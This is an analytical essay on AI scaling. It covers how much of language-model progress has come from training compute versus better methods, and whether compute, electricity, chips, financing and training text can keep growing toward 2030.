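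Ord's calculation is for halving the whole loss, including the part due to the unpredictability of text, because Kaplan's law has no irreducible part. Halving only the reducible loss takes much less compute. Liu and Gore estimate that the reducible loss falls as compute to the power of −1/6, so halving it takes 2⁶ = 64 times the compute. The corrected Chinchilla constants give about 49 times. Under those constants, no amount of compute could halve Chinchilla's total loss, because half of that loss is well below the irreducible minimum. Barkeshli and colleagues found that leaving out the minimum can make an exponent look less than half its true size.

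Reducible loss is a better measure than total loss of what a model still has to learn, but using it makes the outlook for scaling only somewhat better. Halving Chinchilla's reducible loss would lower its total loss by about 4 percent, and halving it again would take another 49 times the compute.

The usual reply is that small reductions in loss can make a model much more useful. Ord accepts that this is possible, noting that a system able to replace half of human labor would justify enormous costs, and that financial returns might grow faster than compute even if accuracy grows very slowly. Chinchilla gives some support for this. Under the corrected constants, its loss should be only about 1 percent lower than Gopher's, yet it got 32 percent of the MMLU questions wrong, compared with Gopher's 40 percent. Its reducible loss should be about 14 percent lower, which is much closer to the relative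 drop in exam errors. This is only one comparison, and Chinchilla also had a better optimizer.

Cutting the error rate per step from 10 percent to 1 percent raises success on a 50-step task from 0.5 to 61 percent. But if errors per step fell in proportion to the reducible loss, that cut would take 10⁶ times the compute under Liu and Gore's exponent, the same factor Ord calculated for halving the total loss. No scaling law ties errors per step to loss in this way, and developers can also reduce errors through RL or by giving a model ways to check its work. The case for large gains in usefulness at an affordable cost therefore depends heavily on methods other than scaling up pre-training.

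### Learning from few examples and learning on the job

Another objection is that current models lack people's ability to learn from little data and to keep learning on the job, and that more scale won't supply it. Patel's skeptic points out that a model trained on the equivalent of 20,000 years of human input could correctly name Tom Cruise's mother as Mary Lee Pfeiffer and still fail to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A child who hears that the sun is at the center of the solar system immediately sees the night sky differently, but training a model on a single copy of Copernicus would not produce a similar shift, because each example changes the model's parameters only slightly.

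The believer replies that evolution gave people a head start, as Amodei also argues, and that larger models may develop better ways of learning. Developers can also get models to learn more from the same text. But even the 4 billion tokens of mathematical text that were enough in the Kim team's experiment would take a person about 70 years to read at eight hours a day.

Theories from 2026 differ on how much models can gain from reusing data. Liu and Gore think pre-training is limited mainly by the number of training steps, so once a dataset is large and varied enough, further passes over it could keep lowering the loss. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) applies the quantization model and reaches a less hopeful conclusion. If a model needs a minimum number of different examples to learn a rare skill, repeating the same ones won't supply them. This matters most for specialized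 work, where the relevant text is scarce.

Proponents have three replies about learning after deployment. The first is that a model can learn from its context. A model given Copernicus's book, for example, can use the book's ideas throughout a conversation without any change to its parameters. This takes few examples, but the model loses what it learned when the conversation ends, and processing the book again next time uses more inference compute. The model also has to be good enough at learning from context to build on what it reads, which is harder than looking things up.

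A system can also keep notes and reread them later. This works well for facts and instructions, such as a client's dislike of phone calls, but less well for skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words.

Further training can change the model itself, but one worker's experience is very little data by pre-training standards. A developer could pool the experience of many copies doing similar work and train the next version on it. Any one copy would learn more slowly than a human does, but every copy would benefit. This approach would suit common jobs better than unusual ones, and would depend on customers letting the developer use their data.

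In 2026, Patel noticed a gap between models' fluent conversation and their automation of white-collar work. An inability to learn on the job would explain the gap, but so would unreliability, since a model that makes a mistake on one step in twenty fails most 50-step tasks. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by giving a system the same job for several months, letting it keep notes and receive any retraining, and checking whether it improves as a new employee would. If models make fewer mistakes in general but the system is no better in its sixth month than in its first, a forecast based on compute will be too early for the jobs in which experience matters most.

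## How much of past progress compute explains

Researchers compare the test scores, training compute and release dates of released AI models to estimate how much of the improvement came from compute and how much from better methods. The data are messier than in a controlled experiment because developers rarely change only one thing between models.

### Scores of 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They fitted this formula:

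ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β·log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which keeps the formula from predicting a score above 100 percent. The period term covers improvements in method that the whole field shared, the developer term covers what one company does consistently better than others, and the model term covers whatever remains.

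The slope β was 0.79, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a right answer by 2.2, which would raise a model's score from 50 percent to about 69 percent. The slope can also be used to convert other effects into compute. Shared methods added 0.69 to the log-odds between the first period and the last, which had the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2 percent. In the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6 percent. Mertens and colleagues divide the difference like this (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding):

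| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared methods | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

On these numbers, compute accounts for more than the whole improvement, and GPT-4.5 scored lower than a typical OpenAI model with the same compute would have. When the team divides up each model's score instead of the improvement, compute accounts for 77 percent of Llama 2's score and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's. Their headline claim that compute explains 80 to 90 percent of frontier performance is based on this second calculation. Yet across all 809 models, compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores.

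### Why both figures can be right

GPT-4.5 used an estimated 5,000 times the compute of Llama 2 70B, a gap large enough to outweigh almost any difference in method. But most pairs of models are much closer in compute. Among the major developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, even after allowing for developer and release period. At a slope of 0.79, a 41-fold efficiency advantage adds about 1.3 in log-odds, while a tenfold compute advantage adds only 0.8. An efficient model can therefore easily beat a less efficient one trained with ten times the compute.

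The sample also includes many modified versions of the same base models. On the public leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 models derive from 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assign a modified model the compute of its base model, so compute can't explain any difference between two versions of the same base. Among the 122 models from major developers, compute's share of the variation rises to 45 percent.

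The frontier result is less secure than the headline suggests, because it is essentially the slope multiplied by the number of orders of magnitude of compute between the two models, and both numbers are doubtful. The compute figure for GPT-4.5, 10^27.6 FLOP, is an outside estimate from LifeArchitect.ai. It is about 200 times the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* gives for GPT-4, whereas compute grew only about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. If GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute, compute would account for 1.9 of the 2.5 at the same slope.

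The slope is also much flatter for large models. It is 1.10 for the smaller half of the major developers' models and 0.47 for the larger half. With a slope of 0.47 and the original compute estimate, compute would account for 1.7 of the 2.5, and shared methods would be equivalent to about 50 times the compute instead of 7.5 times. Each half has only 61 models, so these numbers are rough, but they suggest that better methods could explain much more of the progress.

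Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates and found that compute was still the largest contributor. The top model in that reduced dataset is DeepSeek V3, listed at 10^25.8 FLOP. That figure appears to count all 671 billion of the model's parameters, but V3 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 37 billion of them on each token. If so, the figure is about 18 times too high. With the lower figure and the same slope, compute would explain only about 0.5 of a 1.8 rise in log-odds, so I wouldn't put much weight on this check.

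The study also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because it has no data on their inference compute. With them included, scale explained less of the progress at the frontier but was still the largest factor. Results were similar on a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute explained 73 to 75 percent of frontier progress, but efficiency varied 186-fold between models.

### An estimated gain of 22,000 times

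An older estimate covers a longer period and uses prediction error instead of exam scores. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, analyzed about 230 models from 2012 to 2023 that researchers had tested on standard collections of text. They started from the Chinchilla formula but let each parameter and each token count for more every year:

N_eff = N·e^(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D·e^(b(Y − Y₀))

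Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are fitted rates of improvement. Since compute is proportional to N times D, effective compute grows at the rate a + b from better methods alone. The fit implies that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Between 2014 and 2023, progress in methods would have been equivalent to about 22,000 times more compute, while physical compute grew about a millionfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, methods contributed 4.3 and physical compute 6, so physical compute accounts for slightly under 60 percent of the total.

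Ho's team also used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit. The calculation adds the contributing factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each improves the prediction. Larger models and datasets accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the improvement, depending on which models the team compared. Better methods accounted for 41 percent of the improvement between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 one, but only about 7 percent between an early transformer from 2018 and GPT-3, because OpenAI had scaled up so much.

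Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain, and no comparison in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean a developer could now match an old model with 1/22,000 of its compute. They also can't separate the effect of better methods from that of better training text.

### Improvements that grow with scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the 22,000-fold gain. They ran ablations, changing one component of a model at a time and measuring how much the change raised or lowered the compute needed. The components included the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and the way the network represents word order. Most of these changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

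The comparison started from the LSTM, a type of recurrent network that was standard before the transformer. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern transformer 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9 because the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and better data brings the total gain to a factor of about 76. That leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

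These experiments used very small models, and the explanation seems to be that some improvements are worth more at larger scale. When Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of various sizes up to 29 million parameters, the reducible loss fell with training compute C as C^−0.067 for LSTMs and C^−0.093 for transformers. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to C^(0.093/0.067), or about C^1.39. The transformer's advantage grows as C^0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies that advantage by about 2.4.

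The transformer is a scale-dependent improvement over the LSTM. In the experiments, its advantage grew from 7.9-fold to 29-fold as the target loss got lower. A scale-independent improvement, which a better optimizer appears to be, saves the same fraction of compute at every size.

The move from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's is also scale-dependent, for a different reason. Kaplan's rule gave nearly the right model size in the range where his team tested it, but the error grew as developers extrapolated. Putting the pieces together for a typical notable model of 2023, with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives this reconstruction:

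| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of the gain, in OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360× | 100% |

The total is within a factor of 6.5 of the older estimate, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of it. I find the explanation convincing, but the 88 percent is much less certain than it looks, because the reconstruction extrapolates from tiny models over several orders of magnitude. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. LSTMs might also look better if researchers had spent as many years learning to scale them as they have spent on transformers.

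If the explanation is right, part of the gain can't be credited to compute or algorithms alone. Switching from an LSTM to a transformer is worth about 8 times the compute at the smallest scale and about 350 times at the 2023 scale. The difference, about 1.6 orders of magnitude, required both the transformer and the larger scale. A calculation that adds the compute first therefore credits the algorithm with the whole 350-fold gain, while one that adds the transformer first credits it with only the 8-fold gain.

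This also complicates the multiplier that converts physical compute into effective compute. A hypothetical series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, all using the same method, would appear to gain about 63 percent a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs. Its advantage over ordinary transformers would stay at a constant factor of two, so by that measure there would be no algorithmic progress. A forecaster who extends a transformer scaling curve and then adds the historical rate of algorithmic progress may therefore count the same gain twice.

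It isn't clear whether improvements since the transformer have also been scale-dependent. In Gundlach's experiments, a transformer with 2017-style components had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope of exam scores against compute steepened between 2022 and 2025. They estimated that it was 25 percent steeper in the last period than in the first, but the estimate was too noisy to rule out no change.

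### A common scale for benchmarks

Most benchmarks are useful for only a few years, because early models fail nearly every question and later models get nearly all of them right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks and 179 models into one scale with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is now a model's capability rather than compute, D is the difficulty of the benchmark, and α controls how quickly the score rises with capability. σ is an S-shaped function that goes from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty is expected to score 50 percent. Two models can then be compared even if nobody has given them the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take.

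On this scale, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues estimated how much of this came from compute by looking at three families of Meta's LLaMA models. The models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe, so comparing them isolates the effect of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 0.39 units on average. After removing that effect from the frontier models, they found that better methods added about 0.3 units a year, which is equivalent to cutting the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold each year.

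That would mean that methods account for more than half of recent progress, whereas Mertens and colleagues attribute most of it to compute. One reason for the difference is that the Rosetta Stone data include reasoning models. Another is that the compute effect is estimated from only three model families with four models each, and the estimates differ between families. The annual saving could plausibly be anything from no improvement to 50-fold. At fixed compute, better methods could have added 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, which is 18 to 91 percent of the total.

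Other estimates of the rate are closer together. The forum post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists the 8-month halving time from Ho's earlier study, a guess by Amodei equivalent to 6 months, and an estimate from *The Price of Progress* equivalent to 7½ months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates measure different things. The first is based on loss, the second is an executive's guess, and the third is based on the falling price of running models.

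### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the small models

GPT-4.5 disappointed many users when OpenAI released it in February 2025. It was the best model in the Mertens data, but on the Rosetta Stone scale it scored 2.09, above GPT-4 (1.60) but below both o1 (2.28), which OpenAI had released a few months earlier, and o1-mini (2.16), a smaller reasoning model.

At 0.39 units per tenfold increase, 200 times GPT-4's compute should have added about 0.9 units even without better methods, but GPT-4.5 gained only 0.49. If GPT-4.5 used only ten times GPT-4's compute, scaling explains most of the gain, but then two years of better methods added almost nothing. Either the benchmarks don't measure some of what makes a larger model better, or pre-training had become a less productive use of compute than one would expect from the LLaMA models.

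GPT-5 is a harder case for a forecaster who tracks only training compute. OpenAI has not published a figure, but GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. It still scored 2.65 with its reasoning set to high, a gain of 0.56 in about six months, which is roughly a year's progress at the usual rate. Much of the gain probably came from RL and longer reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that the switch to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, though it required substantially more compute at inference.

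GPT-5 shows that the best model need not be the one with the most training compute. That doesn't mean compute stopped mattering, because longer reasoning uses compute too.

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B beats Falcon 180B, for example, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5 percent of the parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, Hooker finds the same trend across two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard. Her earlier paper *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) also questioned whether bigger is always better, in the context of whether regulators can use compute to identify risky models.

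Parameter count is a poor measure of compute, though. Llama 3 8B had one twenty-second of Falcon 180B's parameters, but Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with Falcon's 3.5 trillion, so it used about a fifth of the compute. That is still a fivefold improvement in well under a year, but much less than the parameter counts suggest. Similarly, Erdil's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (2024) found that the best models of late 2024 had about a tenth of GPT-4's parameters, but this doesn't show that developers were using a tenth of its compute.

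A small model can also benefit from compute that went into another model. In the Mertens data, the smallest major-developer model to pass 15 percent on MMLU-Pro, Nvidia's Minitron 4B, used 50 times less compute than the first one to do so. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and then training the result to imitate the original, and the compute figure covers only the last stage. Ho and colleagues left such models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress for this reason.

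Hooker's examples also all compare newer models with older ones. They show that reaching a fixed level of performance takes less compute over time, which Mertens and colleagues find too. For a forecast of transformative AI, the more important comparison is between small and large models trained at the same time with equally good methods, and there the large models usually still perform better.

### The capability trend to late 2026

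The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the Rosetta Stone method to new models and rescales the results. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra put GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The rise from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra is about 16 points a year, close to the 14 points a year Epoch AI reports since September 2024.

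Progress seems to have sped up in 2024. The Rosetta Stone analysis puts the change in April, when the annual gain rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units. The first reasoning models came out some months later, so they can't be the whole explanation. But the statistical test also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none.

The other widely used measure is METR's time horizon. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, so the horizon doesn't show how long the model can work alone. At a stricter success rate, such as 80 percent, the horizon is shorter.

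METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, gave time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every 196 days since 2019. A correction in March 2026 lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR said that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the chart is of little use for judging whether progress sped up or slowed down later in 2026.

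The two measures agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues found that capability scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their formula gives GPT-5 a time horizon of about three hours, close to METR's figure. But both measures rely heavily on tasks that a computer can score, and neither shows how much of a real job a model can do.

Researchers also can't tell from index scores what caused an improvement without knowing the new models' training compute, which developers keep secret. A steady rise in the index from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra could come from a much larger training run, or from one of similar size with better methods and more RL, so the continued trend alone doesn't establish that compute was the cause.

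### Compute, money and staff grew together

A company that raises ten times as much money buys more chips, but it also hires more researchers, pays for better data and runs more experiments. If its next model is better, a regression on compute can attribute the whole improvement to compute, which overstates compute's importance. The developer term in the Mertens formula removes advantages that a company had throughout the period, but not advantages that grew with its compute.

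A different bias makes compute look less important than it is. Researchers use compute to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and some improvements may only be noticeable in large experiments. DeepMind, for example, trained more than 400 models to work out the Chinchilla rule. Studies of released models generally count only the compute used to train each model, so they count the benefit of those experiments as algorithmic progress.

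The same overlap makes the rate of algorithmic progress hard to measure. Larger models and new methods arrived together, so their effects are difficult to separate, according to Ho's 2024 study. Gundlach and colleagues report Whitfill's argument that correcting for the link between a model's scale and its measured efficiency could reduce the estimated gain by about a factor of ten.

Better data may also explain some of the progress. Gundlach and colleagues cite a claimed tenfold efficiency gain from one carefully filtered dataset, although most older web datasets in the same study were within a factor of three of each other. They also cite a September 2026 piece by Patel and Han, *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. If better data caused much of the progress, its source matters. Text that a model filtered or wrote depends partly on compute, while text that experts wrote for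 training depends on money and human labor, which may not grow at the same rate.

A cleaner test would train models with old and new recipes, from the smallest scale up to the compute of a current frontier model, and put equal effort into tuning each recipe. Gundlach and colleagues did this with models that took a few days to train on eight GPUs. Doing it at the frontier would mean paying for an enormous training run with a recipe that the developer already expected to perform worse.

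## How fast compute and data can keep growing

If compute has driven much of AI's progress, a forecaster needs to know how long it can keep growing at its past rate. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of four- to sixfold. At that rate, it grows tenfold roughly every 17 months.

These estimates stop in mid-2025. The largest known training run is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges in a footnote that data on closed models are thin after early 2025. The fivefold rate therefore describes the years from GPT-3 to Grok 4, and nobody outside the companies knows whether GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra followed it. Some older figures are also in doubt. Mertens and colleagues used an outside estimate of GPT-4.5's training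 compute that is eight times the Grok 4 figure, but Epoch AI has not adopted it.

### Where the growth came from

Epoch AI has split the growth in training compute since 2018 into three parts. Each year, frontier developers used 1.69 times as many chips, each chip was 1.41 times as fast, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. The product is 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2 that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because many models lack data on at least one part.

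A forecaster also wants to know how much of this developers paid for. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while their hardware cost grew 1.9-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.3 times as much performance as the year before. Combining this with the growth in run length gives a rough split:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth, in OOMs |
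|---|---|---|
| Spending on hardware | 1.9 | 48% |
| Performance per dollar | 1.3 | 20% |
| Longer training runs | 1.5 | 32% |
| Total | 3.8 | 100% |

The shares are approximate because the figures come from different samples, but Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* also attributes most of the growth to higher spending.

Developers can't keep increasing training compute through longer runs for much longer. Instead of training for more than about nine months, a developer would do better to start later with newer chips and methods. Epoch AI finds that run length has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and expects frontier runs to reach nine months around 2027. If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, annual growth in training compute will fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

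### The 2024 forecast

In *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, a study from 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that would be technically feasible by the end of the decade. The largest runs at the time used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six years of fourfold growth would bring that to 2 × 10²⁹, which is about as far beyond GPT-4 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch AI judged this feasible after estimating four limits separately:

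| Limit | Largest run it would allow in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chip production | 1 × 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 1 × 10³² |

Latency limits training speed because a network's layers have to run one after another, and successive batches of text have to be processed in order. Past a certain point, adding chips no longer shortens a training run. This limit probably won't matter before 2030.

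The forecast has held up so far. Growth of fourfold a year implied a largest run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2025, and Grok 4 used 2.5 times that. From there, growth of 3.3-fold a year would reach 2 × 10²⁹ by mid-2030. But Epoch AI assessed only whether such a run was feasible, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars it would require.

### Electricity

Epoch AI thought electricity would probably be the first limit that growing training runs would hit. It started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 chips drawing about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, lower-precision arithmetic to halve energy use again, and runs to last three times as long. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly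 6 gigawatts (GW).

The 2024 study also projected that American data centers would have about 30 GW for AI by 2030, of which the best-supplied company might get a third, or about 10 GW. OpenAI may have that much sooner. Its data centers had 0.2 GW of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. That is a company's target, and much of the capacity will be used to serve customers instead of training models.

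Single AI data centers have grown quickly too. The largest is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts in Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If that continued, the record would pass 5 gigawatts, the top of the range Epoch AI had expected for 2030, in late 2028.

Spending more money can speed up electricity grid expansion only to a limited extent. Epoch AI found that new transmission lines in the United States typically take about ten years, and that new power plants had recently waited an average of five years for a connection. Developers can avoid some of this delay by building gas plants next to their data centers, which takes less than two years. A gas plant costs about $900 per kilowatt, or $2,500 with carbon capture, while the chips that use a kilowatt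 cost about $17,000, so a developer that can afford the chips can also afford to overpay for power. Epoch AI thought this approach would work up to about 100 GW, beyond which it would be unprecedented.

Public opposition could make electricity a tighter limit than these costs suggest. When Amazon arranged to take up to 960 megawatts directly from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, two utilities tried to limit it to 300, arguing that the deal let Amazon avoid its share of the cost of the grid. Households that pay for the same grid have a similar reason to object, and transmission lines often meet political resistance. Epoch AI's forecast does not quantify any of this. If one county refuses a data center, the developer may build in another, but a state or national restriction would lower the limit for everyone. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a follow-up to the 2024 study, lists tight regulation among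 the most credible reasons growth might depart from its trend.

### Chips and memory

The usual unit for comparing stocks of chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. If one company can get at most a fifth of the world's supply, that supply would have to reach about 100 million for a company to do the run.

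Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, triple the total a year earlier. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Buyers added about 13 million in 2025. If 2.5-fold growth continues, they would add 33 million in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, and the total would pass 100 million during 2027. By this count, chip sales are well ahead of what the 2024 forecast required.

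The main bottlenecks in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory. Processor factories had spare capacity, since Nvidia's H100s used only about 5 percent of the relevant capacity at TSMC, which makes them. Epoch AI expected packaging and memory to let chip production grow by 30 to 100 percent a year. Recent figures suggest that memory has held the industry back less than it might have. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The first measure accounts for memory and communication between chips, so these seem to have improved faster than raw speed.

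The supply of compute is still short of demand. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry is on course to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026 without buying enough compute, and the hourly price of a GPU had risen about 30 percent by May. According to a research summary from the same month in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, demand for tokens is growing much faster than supply. This holds back training in the short run, because developers fund larger training runs by serving customers, and the chips that serve customers can't train the next model at the same time.

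### Construction times

Larger projects also take longer to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives these estimates:

| Investment in compute | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Its own chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | A new data center | 1–2 years |
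| $10–30 billion | A very large data center and a power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Longer lead times slow growth because investors prefer to expand in steps and see the returns from one step before paying for the next. Epoch AI calculated that OpenAI's compute, then worth over $15 billion and growing 2.2-fold a year, would reach a trillion dollars around 2030 if the trend continued, but only around 2035 once lead times were included. It said the effect might be half as large.

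The slowdown hasn't appeared yet. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Builders have sometimes been much faster than the table suggests. xAI finished its first Colossus data center in 122 days, and Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build. But most compute in use today came from projects in the middle rows of the table. Lead times of four or five years would matter only once the industry needed many more chip factories than it has.

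### Investment and revenue

The argument from lead times also assumes that investors wait for returns, but some have not. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for data centers in the United States when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt financing this buildout. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's AI chips (TPUs), which Anthropic leases for five years, and about $15.2 billion to build the data centers that house them.

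Most of the lenders have a guarantee from Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPUs, Broadcom will cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The largest part of the guaranteed debt pays 5.75 percent interest, while lenders without the guarantee, who are also repaid last, get 8.5 percent. Google gives similar support to the data center loans. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on frontier compute.

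That seems right for the next year or two, but it is only one case, and the company's revenue has grown exceptionally fast. The guarantees also mean that if their customer's revenue fell short, Broadcom and Google would take losses just when the industry needed them to support the next round of loans. Amodei's worry about going bankrupt on a trillion-dollar order reflects the same risk for the buyer, because a developer has to commit to the compute before it knows how much the compute will earn.

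### The stock of text

In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that training datasets would grow to about the size of the whole stock of public human text sometime between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI's scaling study estimated that the indexed web contains about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, with a plausible range of 100 trillion to 3,000 trillion. The largest known training sets at the time had about 15 trillion tokens. Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 500 trillion tokens would be enough to train a model with 25 trillion parameters. That would take about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a little less than the 2030 forecast.

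Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, argues that text will run out sooner because the Chinchilla rule no longer describes how developers train models. Mixture-of-experts models reach a given loss with less compute but need more text. A model that uses 1/32 of its parameters on each token may train best on 240 tokens per active parameter. At that ratio, a training run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, and one of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need 1,400 trillion. The largest datasets that developers had disclosed when Nesov wrote contained 36 to 40 trillion tokens.

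Repeating data makes up part of the difference. Nesov reads the experiments on repeated text as showing that five passes over a dataset are nearly as good as five times as much new text, and that up to fifteen passes still help somewhat. Forty trillion tokens repeated five times would then be equivalent to about 200 trillion new tokens, half of what the smaller run needs. For the larger run, a developer would have to find 100 trillion good tokens and repeat them 14 times. One reader replied that large datasets may already contain a lot of hidden repetition. Twenty explanations of the same equation teach a model little more about it than ten do, so repeating a very large dataset might help less than the small experiments suggest.

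Images and video could provide about as much training data as text. Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. If each image or second is worth 22 tokens, they add about 400 trillion tokens. But plausible values range from 2 to 290 tokens per image, which is the main reason the 2024 forecast's estimate of the data limit spans more than three orders of magnitude. It's also unclear how much models learn about reasoning from video.

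Models can write more training data themselves, but this takes additional compute. Epoch AI considered a developer that wants to train a model with ten times the compute of its current one. The current model can use ten times as much compute on each output by reasoning step by step, which by Epoch AI's earlier estimate raises the quality to about that of a model trained with ten times the compute. Producing a full training set this way takes about as much compute as the training itself, which doubles the total. That is manageable if the quality holds up, but Epoch AI called the calculation very speculative and left synthetic data out of its forecast.

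Reinforcement learning needs less human text than pretraining, but good practice environments become the scarce input. Nobody has a count of these environments like the one for web pages.

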